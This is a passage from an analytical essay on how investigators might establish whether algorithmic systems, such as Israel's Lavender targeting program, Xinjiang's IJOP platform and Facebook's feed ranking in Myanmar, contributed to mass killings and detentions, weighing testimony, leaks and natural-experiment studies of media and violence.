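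Some of this is compatible with what the officers said, because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. The army's denial that any program makes predictions is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, which +972 Magazine obtained on video, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a program that rates people by their similarity to known militants. He said that the army had used it in May 2021 and that "we rank the results and determine the threshold". He had little reason to invent this, so the lecture is good evidence that the army had such a program, though it is not evidence of how officers used it in October 2023.

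Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred from the lecture and a book by the unit's commander that the method was probably "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give the program a group of people they believe to be militants and a much larger unlabeled population, and the program looks for people who resemble the group. The commander's book suggests traits such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones, but many civilians in a war zone do both.

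The researchers also found data that the army had apparently posted online by mistake, in the code of its evacuation website. The data included population figures for each of the 620 blocks into which the army had divided Gaza, and these figures matched a ten-year-old census. An officer who relied on them could badly misjudge how many people a strike would kill.

This work shows how the tools could go wrong, but Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army had used them. In the accompanying news release, it called for impartial investigations into whether the tools had unlawfully contributed to civilian deaths, and said the army had not answered its questions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

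### What UN bodies found about AI in Gaza

The UN body that went furthest on AI relied on press reports. The UN Special Committee's *Report of the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices* (2024) expresses concern about deaths "apparently caused by" AI-enhanced targeting. Israel has never let the committee into the occupied territories, and the report's paragraph on AI cites what it calls credible media reports, giving seven articles as examples. Three are from +972 Magazine, and a fourth, from the Guardian, uses testimony from the same six officers, which +972 shared with the Guardian before publication. The seven articles therefore contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

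The report also uses hedges such as "reportedly" and "purportedly". The committee's public statement, as quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, omits them and presents AI targeting "with minimal human oversight" as fact. Someone who cited only the statement could easily believe that the UN had investigated how officers reviewed targets.

Other UN investigators had better evidence, but about different questions. The UN Human Rights Office (2024) examined six attacks, verified 218 deaths and identified the types of bomb that Israel had probably used, but that evidence doesn't show how a name got onto a list. The UN Commission of Inquiry's *Legal analysis of the conduct of Israel in Gaza* (2025) applied the standard of "reasonable grounds to conclude" and found that Israel had committed genocide. Its evidence on killings includes the use of heavy unguided bombs in crowded neighbourhoods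 and the shooting of civilians on evacuation routes. As with the UN finding on Minab, none of these findings depended on what software had done.

Later reporting has added more about the army's policies than about Lavender. In December 2024 the New York Times described an order of 7 October 2023 that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on an ordinary fighter. This supports what +972's sources had said about how many civilian deaths were permitted. The Times also reported that the army used up much of its prewar target list within days and then turned to AI to find more targets.

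In August 2025 journalists published figures from an Israeli intelligence database, and the UN Commission of Inquiry cites them. By May 2025 the database listed 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead, when about 53,000 Palestinians had been killed. The commission concludes that 83% of the dead were civilians. The true share may be lower, since the army may not have identified every fighter it killed. The figure covers the whole campaign and cannot show how many deaths were due to software. In March 2026, the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* still cited media investigations as the evidence that Israeli analysts had failed to check AI-recommended targets properly.

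### Separating the program from the policy

Critics often list the software's faults alongside its users' choices. Sylvia (2025), for example, mentions flawed data and biased models together with a high tolerance for civilian casualties. An investigator needs to separate the two. According to +972's sources, commanders, not Lavender, decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, to bomb them at home, to use unguided bombs on junior members and to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each of them.

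In some strikes the policy clearly mattered more. One source said the army had authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to assassinate Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. The army presumably didn't need a program to identify Nofal as a militant.

Causation is harder to apportion for the strikes on junior militants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program marks 1,000 men and is wrong about 100 of them. The air force bombs each man at home, killing him and four civilians. Analysts working by hand could have marked only 100 men in the same period, with the same error rate.

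| Version of events | Homes bombed | Men killed whom someone had wrongly marked | Other civilians killed | Total civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, with strikes on homes allowed | 1,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| The same program without its errors | 900 | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Lists drawn up by hand | 100 | 10 | 400 | 410 |
| Program, but the air force strikes each man only when he is alone | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

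Correcting every error would save 500 civilians, returning to handmade lists would save 3,690, and banning the bombing of homes would save 4,000. The program and the policy of bombing homes are both but-for causes of most of the same deaths.

In Gaza the policy and the software were probably connected. +972's sources said the army first decided to target tens of thousands of junior militants and then concluded it needed automation to find them. If commanders would have dropped that plan without the software, the software also helps explain the policy.

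Even full access to Lavender might not show who died because of it. According to the +972 article, the army stopped checking the results of strikes on junior militants whom AI had marked. Officers learned whether the building had blown up, but not how many people had died or whether the target was among them. Three sources had seen the army bomb a family's home when the target was not there. An investigator would therefore have to match the target list with hospital records, death registers and relatives' accounts.

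### What Microsoft could see

A company that supplies an army may hold useful records. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its Azure cloud service or its AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, so its finding is weak evidence that no such use occurred.

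In August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had stored huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Their sources said officers had used the calls to help choose bombing targets. Microsoft began another review, this time of records such as its accounts and internal messages. In September it said it had found evidence for parts of the story, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It also cut off some services to a unit of the defence ministry.

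So Microsoft could tell roughly what the military had bought, how much it used and where the data was, but without opening the customer's files it could not tell whether an officer had listened to a particular call before a strike. An investigator could compare records of when the unit used each service with the times of strikes, which might help without revealing any content.

### Taking apart a police app in Xinjiang

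Investigators obtained part of the software for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police use in Xinjiang. According to SecurityWeek, the platform gathers data from sources including facial-recognition cameras, checkpoints, bank records and home visits. It flags people as potentially threatening, and Human Rights Watch found that officials sent some of them to political education camps.

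Human Rights Watch (2019) studied a mobile app that officials use to connect to the platform. It obtained a copy in early 2018 and reverse-engineered it, turning it back into readable code. The Berlin security firm Cure53 also worked on the analysis, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here’s How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*. The researchers examined the forms officers had to fill in, the menu options and the tasks the platform could send them. Grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, rarely socialising with neighbours and using a phone registered to somebody else.

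The app's code is stronger evidence of the rules than an officer's memory, because other experts can examine it. But the app is only the part of the system on the officer's phone, so its code could not show how the central platform weighed the data. It also contained no record of what happened to any particular person. The copy dated from early 2018, and the rules may have been different when the mass detentions began the year before.

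### A leaked list of detainees

In December 2020 Human Rights Watch published its analysis of a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. The list recorded that the IJOP had flagged them and gave reasons for their detention. One woman's entry cited links to a "sensitive" country and recorded calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Researchers called the number and reached her sister, who said that police had interrogated the woman around that time. This is unusually good evidence because it connects the platform to a named person and an outsider confirmed some of the details.

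But a list of detainees leaves out people the platform flagged but the police let go. An internal bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 partly fills this gap. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and arrested another 706, or 67% in total. A flag therefore made detention likely but not automatic.

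The police might also have detained many of these people without the platform. Another leaked list, from Karakax county, gives reasons for detention such as having too many children, wearing a veil or applying for a passport, which local officials could have known anyway. Radio Free Asia has reported that some officials had detention quotas. Under a quota, the platform might have changed who went to a camp without changing how many people did.

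China's government says that the camps were vocational training centres that helped to prevent terrorism, and that everyone had "graduated" by the end of 2019. It describes its surveillance as ordinary policing that does not target any ethnic group, and its embassy in London said the documents published in 2019 were fabricated. In August 2022, after interviewing 40 people and studying official documents, the UN human rights office found that arbitrary and discriminatory detention in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. This finding concerned the detentions as a whole, not the platform's role in any particular one. China rejected the assessment as based on disinformation.

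### Which method answers which question

| Method | Does it show the system's rules? | Does it link an output to a named victim? | Does it show that the victim would otherwise have been spared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony from insiders | Partly, from memory | Rarely, because officers handled many names | It can help, if they know what other lists existed |
| Reverse engineering | Yes, for the part that investigators obtained | No | No |
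| Leaked decisions | Partly, through the reasons given | Yes | Not without data on people the system did not flag |

In Gaza, the hardest step is linking Lavender to a particular victim. +972 cites the Gaza health ministry's count of about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, or roughly 0.7% of the population. If investigators could show that the air force bombed a family's home only because Lavender had marked someone there, they could conclude that the family would probably have survived those weeks without the mark, even in an area several times as dangerous as the average. In Xinjiang, the leaked list provides the link to particular victims, but it is much less clear that a person on the list would otherwise have stayed free.

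Scores would allow a better test. People just above a cut-off should be very similar to people just below it, except that the system marks only those above. Suppose 1,000 people fall just below the cut-off on one day and 10 of them die in the following month, while 60 of the 1,000 just above it die. If the two groups are otherwise alike, there is at least an 83% probability (1 − 10/60) that a person in the higher group who died would have survived the month without the mark. The same comparison would work for detentions. It requires the scores and fates of people the system did not mark, so a leaked list of targets or detainees would not be enough.

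## Facebook's feed and the killing of the Rohingya

The chain of causes in Myanmar is longer and looser than in Gaza or Xinjiang, because a ranked feed does not put anyone's name on a list. On 25 August 2017 the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), a Rohingya armed group, attacked police and army posts in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The army responded with what it called clearance operations. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the judges in The Gambia's case accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, and found that the violence destroyed all or part of about 392 villages and that more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Facebook had already carried hateful posts about the Rohingya for years when the violence began. Several inquiries have examined what the company contributed, but they addressed different questions and had very different evidence.

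### What the UN mission concluded

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, spoke of the "determining role" of social media. Time, citing Reuters, quotes him as saying that it had "substantively contributed to the level of acrimony and dissension and conflict", and that in Myanmar "social media is Facebook". Darusman was mostly describing how hostile people had become, and he didn't link any killing to a post, although the word "determining" suggests that events would have gone differently without Facebook.

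The mission was more careful in its report that August. Irving explains in *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* that the report called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". It added that the extent to which posts had led to real violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined". The mission left the causal question open partly because it lacked the evidence to answer it, and it regretted that Facebook had not provided data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. Citing "determining role" as the UN's finding gives a remark to the press more weight than the mission's own report.

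The mission also used Facebook posts as evidence of what the generals intended. Irving notes that it relied on a post in which the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, called the "Bengali problem" an "unfinished job". ("Bengali" is a slur that portrays the Rohingya as foreigners.) The post is evidence of his intentions even if nobody read it, but it doesn't show that anyone was influenced by it. Most of the good evidence from Facebook concerns intent rather than influence.

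### Three later inquiries

Facebook hired the consultancy BSR to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, and published the result, *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, in November 2018. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people. They concluded that Facebook had become useful to people who wanted to incite violence, but that nobody fully understood how posts were related to harm offline. BSR focused mostly on future risks, such as the 2020 election, and did not try to determine whether the feed had made the 2017 killings worse. Facebook accepted that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence".

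Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes a much stronger claim. Its researchers interviewed 10 Rohingya activists and refugees and 12 other people, including former Meta staff, Myanmar activists, academics and lawyers. They also studied the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

Their conclusion that Meta substantially contributed to the harm combines two arguments. The first is that Meta's algorithms contributed directly to harm by amplifying hateful content, since advocacy of hatred is itself a human rights harm. The second is that they contributed indirectly to killings, torture and the destruction of homes by "enabling, facilitating, and incentivizing" the military's actions. To test the first argument, an investigator needs to know what people saw. The second also requires an estimate of what soldiers and civilians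 would have done otherwise, which is much harder to establish. Interviews with survivors can't provide that estimate, because people who can describe an attack in detail may not know what the attackers had read on their phones.

Amnesty International also documents years of warnings from Myanmar activists, some of whom travelled to Meta's headquarters in California. The warnings are relevant to Meta's responsibility, but they do not show what effect the feed had. Meta replied that its investments in Myanmar since then had been "significant", and that it could not discuss the earlier period because of pending lawsuits. It declined to answer the specific allegations, which is weak evidence either way.

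The UN's evidence-collecting body for Myanmar, the IIMM, had better records and asked a narrower question. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines posts from July to December 2017 on 43 pages that Facebook later removed, six over human rights violations and 37 for misrepresenting who ran them. The investigators found thousands of posts that met their definition of hate speech, more than 10,000 according to press reports. Many pages shared creators, administrators or editors, and pages often posted from the same IP addresses. The same material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes. The investigators concluded that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military.

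This is strong evidence of who was behind the posts, but it doesn't show what effect they had. Also, only the first 55 days of the six months came before the ARSA attacks, and the three massacres that the International Court of Justice examined at greatest length, at Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, had all taken place by 30 August. Later posts, including Min Aung Hlaing's of 1 September declaring that Myanmar has "no Rohingya race", cannot have contributed to any of them. An investigator who wants to explain a particular massacre should count only the posts that people could have seen before it.

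### Five links from a post to a killing

The claim that Facebook's feed contributed to the killings depends on five links, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones. The ratings below are judgments.

| Link | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The military produced hate speech | Shared administrators and IP addresses found by the IIMM | Very strong |
| Facebook hosted it | The posts themselves and Facebook's admissions | Very strong |
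| Ranking spread it further than an unranked feed would have | Internal documents, mostly about other countries or later years | Moderate |
| People who saw it changed their conduct | An earlier riot, and comments under posts | Moderate for hostility, weak for violence in 2017 |
| The killings were worse as a result | Inference from the other links | Weak |

Hardly anyone outside Myanmar's military disputes the first two. According to Hunt (2026), in *International Court*, The Gambia's lawyers told the court that hundreds of military operatives had run a "systematic campaign" through fake accounts. The New York Times had described a similar operation in 2018, so the two accounts may not be independent, but the records of who ran the pages don't depend on either account. As for hosting, in 2018 Reuters found more than 1,000 examples of hate speech on Facebook, including calls to shoot or exterminate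 Muslims (Taipei Times, 2021). Facebook admitted it had been "too slow" to act. In mid-2014 it had only one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin.

However, hosting a post does not require AI. A company can contribute to an atrocity by running a message board with too few moderators, even if the board shows every post in the order it arrived. In September 2017 people in Myanmar used Facebook's Messenger to spread false warnings of imminent attacks, some addressed to Buddhists and others to Muslims. Local organisations later linked the messages to at least three violent incidents. Because people forwarded the messages privately, ranking had little to do with their spread. An investigator could compare what happened with what would have happened if Facebook had moderated better, had not ranked posts, or had not existed, but only the second comparison isolates the effect of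 the ranking algorithm.

### Whether ranking spread the posts further

There are good general reasons to think that Facebook's feed contributed to the killing of the Rohingya. Facebook designed the feed to keep people on the platform, and angry posts attract comments and shares. In an internal document from August 2019, which Amnesty International quotes, a former employee wrote of "compelling evidence" that features such as virality and recommendations were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished.

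But most of the documents are not about Myanmar in 2017. One of the best-known lines, "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism, comes from internal research in 2016 that, according to the Wall Street Journal, concerned political groups in Germany. Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018 to favour posts that provoked interaction between users, so criticisms of that change don't describe the feed people saw during the massacres.

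Two pieces of evidence come from Myanmar. In a campaign against hate speech, Facebook released "flower speech" stickers that people could post under hateful content to promote peace. An activist who worked on the campaign told Amnesty's researchers that the algorithm counted the stickers as engagement and showed the posts to more people. This is plausible, but as an outsider the activist could not have seen the ranking scores. The second is an internal Facebook document from 2020 about a video of Wirathu, an ultranationalist monk whom Facebook had banned. About 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests another video to someone who has just watched one. Without chaining, the video might have lost up to 70% of its views, though some viewers would have found it another way. The document shows that Facebook's recommendations could spread anti-Muslim content widely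 in Myanmar, but it dates from three years after the massacres and concerns video suggestions rather than the main feed.

A chronological feed might have helped the military in one respect, because it gives more space to accounts that post often, and the military's network was posting the same material on many pages within minutes. Users who followed several of those pages might have seen more of it in a chronological feed than in one that filtered out repetition. Ranking probably mattered most for people who did not follow the pages and saw a post only because a friend had shared it or commented on it. Ranking seems likely to have increased the total audience, but the public evidence is too weak to show whether the increase was closer to 10% or tenfold.

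### Whether the posts changed what people did

The best evidence that a Facebook post could lead to violence in Myanmar is a riot in Mandalay in July 2014. A viral post falsely blamed two Muslim men for the rape of a Buddhist girl, fighting broke out between Buddhists and Muslims, and people died. The rumour was specific and the violence followed quickly, so it is hard to believe that the post made no difference. The authorities temporarily blocked Facebook and also imposed a curfew, so the calm that followed doesn't show what the block achieved. The riot is also a poor guide to an army operation, because civilians started it without orders.

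Comments under posts are weaker evidence. Amnesty International describes a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the UN mission. Users shared it more than 1,000 times, and some called for him to be killed, but many of them may have hated Muslims before they saw the post.

The World Court's judgment offers some support for an effect on attitudes. The judges found that anti-Rohingya hate speech had portrayed the group as subhuman and as a violent threat, and had contributed to a climate that favoured its destruction (quoted in deHahn, 2026, *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*). But they were considering hate speech as evidence of Myanmar's intent, and did not need to separate Facebook's effect from that of newspapers or speeches, or the effect of ranked posts from that of unranked ones.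 Their rejection of The Gambia's incitement claim doesn't rule out an effect from Facebook, because a post can make people more violent without meeting the legal definition of incitement.

### Whether the army needed the feed

The most serious problem for the causal claim is that soldiers did most of the killing, apparently under orders. The UN mission found that the operations showed "a level of preplanning and design", and the army had moved extra troops into Rakhine before the ARSA attacks. In 2020 two former soldiers confessed on video to massacres, and one recalled an order to shoot everyone he saw or heard. The army was also running the propaganda pages, so the commanders who gave such orders probably did not need the posts to persuade them.

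The army had attacked the Rohingya long before Facebook existed. Operations in 1978 and 1991–92 each drove at least 200,000 people into Bangladesh. After Facebook arrived, the state still had other ways to spread hatred. In November 2016 a state newspaper published an article about "human fleas" who are "loathed for their stench". Even if Facebook had shown people nothing about the Rohingya in 2017, they would still have heard similar messages from officials, monks and newspapers.

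There are two replies. One is that the feed created public consent, so the generals expected little opposition at home. Many people in Myanmar did support the operations. But under the 2008 constitution the elected government did not control the army, so it is unclear who would have stopped the generals if the public had objected. In 2021 the army seized power and kept it despite enormous protests. That was a different situation, but it suggests that the generals could do without public approval when they cared enough about the outcome. This reply needs evidence that public opinion made them unsure about the operations or led them to limit them. Minutes of their meetings or messages between them might contain such evidence, but nobody has published any.

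The other reply, that the feed brought more civilians into the attacks, is more promising. Amnesty International reports that local vigilantes often took an active part. Tun, who was 16 at the time, said that Buddhist civilians and soldiers attacked the back of his column of refugees with knives and guns. The World Court found that Myanmar had broken its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to restrain civilians who joined the attacks. Civilians were not under military orders in the same way, so propaganda could have more effect on their choices.

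One Facebook video seems to fit this explanation especially well. *Myanmar's Rohingya People Called 'Muslim Dogs' Before Attacks, ICJ Hears* (Johnson, 2026) reports that The Gambia's lawyers described a soldier who spoke in August 2017 of clearing the villages where "those animals" lived, and said, "If you can carry a sword, carry a sword." But he appears to have been speaking to people in front of him, who would have heard him without Facebook, so the feed could have mattered only for people who watched the video elsewhere. An investigator would want to know whether any of them lived close enough to join an attack and saw the video in time.

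Earlier violence also suggests that local civilians didn't need Facebook to become violent. Buddhists and Muslims fought in Rakhine in 2012, with many deaths and thousands of homes destroyed, when only about 1% of Myanmar's population was online. Rakhine was one of the country's poorest states, so the villagers nearest the killings in 2017 may have used Facebook less than people in the big cities. But one person with a phone can pass on a rumour to a whole village. Reuters also found Facebook posts by soldiers on their way to Rakhine in August 2017, with comments from friends who urged them to attack Muslims. These exchanges may have led some soldiers to kill more readily or go beyond their orders, or they may only reflect what the soldiers already believed.

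The army would probably have attacked the Rohingya in August 2017 whatever the feed had shown. The feed more plausibly increased the number of deaths in some places, by drawing in civilians who would have stayed at home or by making individual soldiers crueller. That would mean it contributed to the atrocity, but nobody knows whether it would account for a handful of the deaths or for thousands. Ranking would account for fewer, since some of the same people would have seen the posts in an unranked feed.

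### The data that could test the weak links

The IIMM studied 43 pages that Facebook had already taken down, so its findings cannot show how much of an ordinary user's feed was hateful. Posts from those pages might have made up one in ten of the posts that people in Rakhine saw, or one in 10,000. To find out, investigators would need a random sample of everything the feed showed there, which only Facebook could provide. The sample would have to include posts that users or moderators later deleted, since some of the worst material was probably among them.

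To test whether ranking spread the posts further, investigators would need the scores and every post that could have appeared each time someone opened the app. They could then reconstruct a chronological feed and compare the audiences, but this would probably underestimate the effect of ranking. Suppose the ranked feed showed a post to 10,000 people, 2% of them shared it, and each share reached another 100 people, for a total audience of 10,000 + 200 × 100 = 30,000. Suppose also that a chronological feed would have halved both the number of people who saw the original and the number who saw each share. If investigators keep the 200 real shares in their reconstruction, they get 5,000 + 200 × 50 = 15,000 and conclude that ranking doubled the audience. But if only 5,000 people had seen the original, only 100 would have shared it, so the audience would have been 5,000 + 100 × 50 = 10,000, which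 means ranking tripled it.

Facebook may also have relevant experiments. According to a leaked document described by the newsletter Big Technology, a researcher at the company turned off ranking for 0.05% of users in early 2018. Facebook had roughly 20 million users in Myanmar, so if the test covered the country in proportion, about 10,000 of them would have had an unranked feed. Investigators could compare how much hate speech these users and other users saw. The comparison would cover a period a few months after the massacres, and it would tend to understate ranking's effect because nearly all of these users' friends still had ranked feeds.

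Testing whether the posts contributed to the violence requires data on exposure by place and date. Investigators would want to know how many people in each township saw anti-Rohingya posts on each day of August 2017, and how many of those views came from army bases. They could compare this with witness accounts of where civilians joined the attacks. If civilians took part just as often where almost nobody had seen the posts, the claim that the posts led them to take part would look weak. If they took part more often where exposure was high, the claim would look stronger, but places with more phones also tend to have better roads and more soldiers, which could explain the difference. Township totals would be enough for a first comparison, so Facebook would not have to reveal what any named person had read.

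It is unclear how much of this still exists. Facebook kept the posts on the pages it removed, but may not have kept records of who saw them or how the algorithm scored them. Shortly before the World Court's judgment, Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) called for digital evidence to be preserved and made available through legal processes, with safeguards for survivors and witnesses. On the role of ranking, the first question for Meta is whether it still has any viewing logs and ranking scores from August 2017.

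## Estimating how much violence a medium adds

Viewing logs from August 2017 would show what people in Myanmar saw on Facebook, but not what they would have done if they had seen something else. Researchers could not ethically test this by broadcasting calls for murder to some villages and not others. Social scientists therefore look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance, such as a hill or a broken cable, determines which of several similar places have access to a medium. The best-known example concerns the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which Hutu extremists, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority.

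### Hills and hate radio in Rwanda

Hutu hardliners founded the radio station RTLM in 1993. It called Tutsi people cockroaches and, once the genocide had begun, urged listeners to kill them. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much violence the broadcasts added by using the fact that Rwanda's hills block radio signals. A village behind a hill might get no signal, while another at the same distance from the transmitter had clear reception. He used radio-engineering software to predict the signal for squares 90 metres across, and calculated the share of each village's area that had reception. He then compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for distance from the transmitter, altitude and how hilly the village itself was. The remaining differences in reception were unrelated to the other village characteristics he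 could check, such as population density and distance to a road.

"Propaganda and Conflict: Evidence from the Rwandan Genocide" measures violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted. About 77,000 faced charges for organised violence, mostly in militias, and 433,000 for violence as individuals. Villages with full reception of the radio station RTLM had 62–69% more prosecutions than villages with none.

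The national effect was much smaller because few villages had good reception. In Yanagizawa-Drott's model, the logarithm of prosecutions rises by about 0.5 as reception goes from none to full. A village with reception in a fifth of its area would therefore have e^(0.5 × 0.2), or about 1.11, times as many prosecutions as the same village without any. He used the model to predict participation if no village had received RTLM, and concluded that the station caused 9.9% of participation, or about 51,000 prosecuted people. The share was 6.5% for individual violence and 29% for militia violence.

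Most of RTLM's effect on militia violence came through reception in neighbouring villages. Militia violence was higher where more people within 10 kilometres could receive the station, regardless of reception in the village itself. Perpetrators have described militia members arriving from nearby hills to lead attacks, so a broadcast could plausibly lead to killings in places it never reached.

Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no significant effect on prosecutions. This supports the conclusion that RTLM's content mattered.

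The 29% figure is much less certain than it looks. It depends mainly on the estimate for neighbouring villages, which is 2.04 with a 95% confidence interval starting at 0.53. Yanagizawa-Drott also had no village-level data on deaths. He suggests that RTLM may have caused about 50,000 deaths, but this assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative. His calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed without RTLM, though the organisers might have moved their broadcasters to Radio Rwanda.

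### What perpetrators said, and who was listening

The political scientist Scott Straus had reached a more sceptical conclusion in an earlier paper, *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. The timing also counts against a large effect, since most of the killing took place in April and the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. But only four of the 34 transcripts that Straus analysed come from April, so he may have missed earlier broadcasts that were just as extreme.

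Straus was arguing against the popular view that radio was the main cause of the genocide, and an effect of 10% is compatible with most of his evidence. In his survey, 15% said that radio led them to take part. A man recruited by a neighbour who had listened to RTLM would truthfully name the neighbour as the reason, so a survey could easily miss the spread between villages. Straus concluded that radio had real but "marginal and conditional" effects, and restated this in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

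The two disagree, however, about which transmitter was stronger. Yanagizawa-Drott, using data from a government agency, puts a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the northwest and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Straus cites a technician's court testimony that the Mount Muhe transmitter was the weaker one. If the technician was right, the reception map is wrong, and the estimates may be wrong too.

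In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans carried radios to work, often on hillsides where the signal was better, and visited neighbours to listen. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also tested whether reception helps predict which of two villages had more prosecutions. Yanagizawa-Drott's model was right 64.4% of the time with reception and 64.5% without it.

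The first objection is right about the measure, but it doesn't show that the study overestimated the effect. If people in villages without a signal walked to the next village to listen, the study would have counted their violence as spreading from neighbours even though RTLM had influenced them directly, but its estimate of the total effect could still be about right. If actual listening differed randomly from what the map predicts, the study would probably have understated the effect of a village's own reception.

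The prediction test is also poor at detecting a small cause. A typical difference in reception changed prosecutions by only 12–13%, and villages differed for many other reasons, so leaving reception out would hardly affect the predictions even if the estimate were correct. Danning accepts that the broadcasts probably contributed to some killings. His employer, the free-speech organisation FIRE, announced the article under a broader headline, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*.

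A 10% effect on participation seems plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on one reception map. Even if the estimate is exactly right, nobody can identify the 51,000 people who would not have taken part without the broadcasts.

### Facebook outages in Germany

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in 4,466 German municipalities over 111 weeks in 2015–17. Two thirds were property damage to refugee homes, and 534 were assaults. The study measured online hostility by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in places where more people used the page. Between a quiet week and a busy one, the extra rise in a municipality with one standard deviation more users was about 35% of the average attack rate.

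The link between posts and attacks could merely mean that hostile towns react more strongly to the news. To test this, Müller and Schwarz looked at eight major Facebook outages and 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a particular week. The link disappeared during both kinds of outage, and there were about 70% fewer attacks during the local internet outages.

The 70% figure is based on very few attacks. An average municipality had 0.0067 incidents a week, so 313 such weeks would normally include only about two. The researchers report similar results with a broader measure covering more than 1,200 outages, but even those would normally coincide with only about eight incidents. The Facebook outages cover far more attacks because they affected the whole country, but there were only eight outages. Outages may also have delayed some attacks until the following week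 instead of preventing them.

In 2017 Germany passed the NetzDG, which threatened large platforms with fines if they failed to remove illegal content. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that attacks on refugees then fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users. This suggests that violence depends on what a platform carries as well as on whether people can access it, but the law changed what platforms deleted, not how they ranked the rest.

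### Where VK spread first in Russia

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) uses a coincidence in how VK, Russia's main social network, spread. Its founder, Pavel Durov, was a student in Saint Petersburg, and the first users were mostly his fellow students. They invited friends and relatives at home, so VK spread faster in cities that happened to have sent more students of about Durov's age to his university. The researchers controlled for the numbers of older and younger students from each city, since some cities might always have sent more people who liked new technology.

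"Social Media and Xenophobia: Evidence from Russia" compared use of the social network VK with the number of hate-crime victims in each city from 2007 to 2015, as recorded by the Russian NGO SOVA. In the cities where a nationalist party had been strongest before VK existed, 10% more VK use led to about 22% more hate crime. Where the party had been weakest, the effect was close to zero. Across all cities, there was no consistent average effect, although the data could not rule out a large one. The effect was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that VK helped people who already shared these views to find one another. Because the effect varied with earlier support for the nationalist party, an investigator should be wary of applying one country's average to a particular town in another.

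### Changing the ranking itself

These studies all measure the effect of access to a medium or of what it carries, not the effect of a ranking algorithm. RTLM had no algorithm, and VK made a ranked feed standard only around 2016, after the hate-crime data end. A Facebook outage removes the ranked feed, but it also removes private messages, groups and posts that users would have seen without ranking. The effect of ranking could be larger than the effect of the whole platform, since an unranked platform might reduce violence.

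To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to change it and leave the rest of the platform alone. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that did this with Meta's help. For three months around the 2020 US election, some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed while others kept the usual one, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. The chronological feed showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook it showed them fewer uncivil posts. It had no detectable effect on political polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the comparison feed was not the one people normally saw.

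*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment run on X without the platform's help. During the 2024 US campaign, 1,256 users installed a browser extension. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, feelings towards the other party were about two points warmer on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer such posts, and about two points colder among those who saw more.

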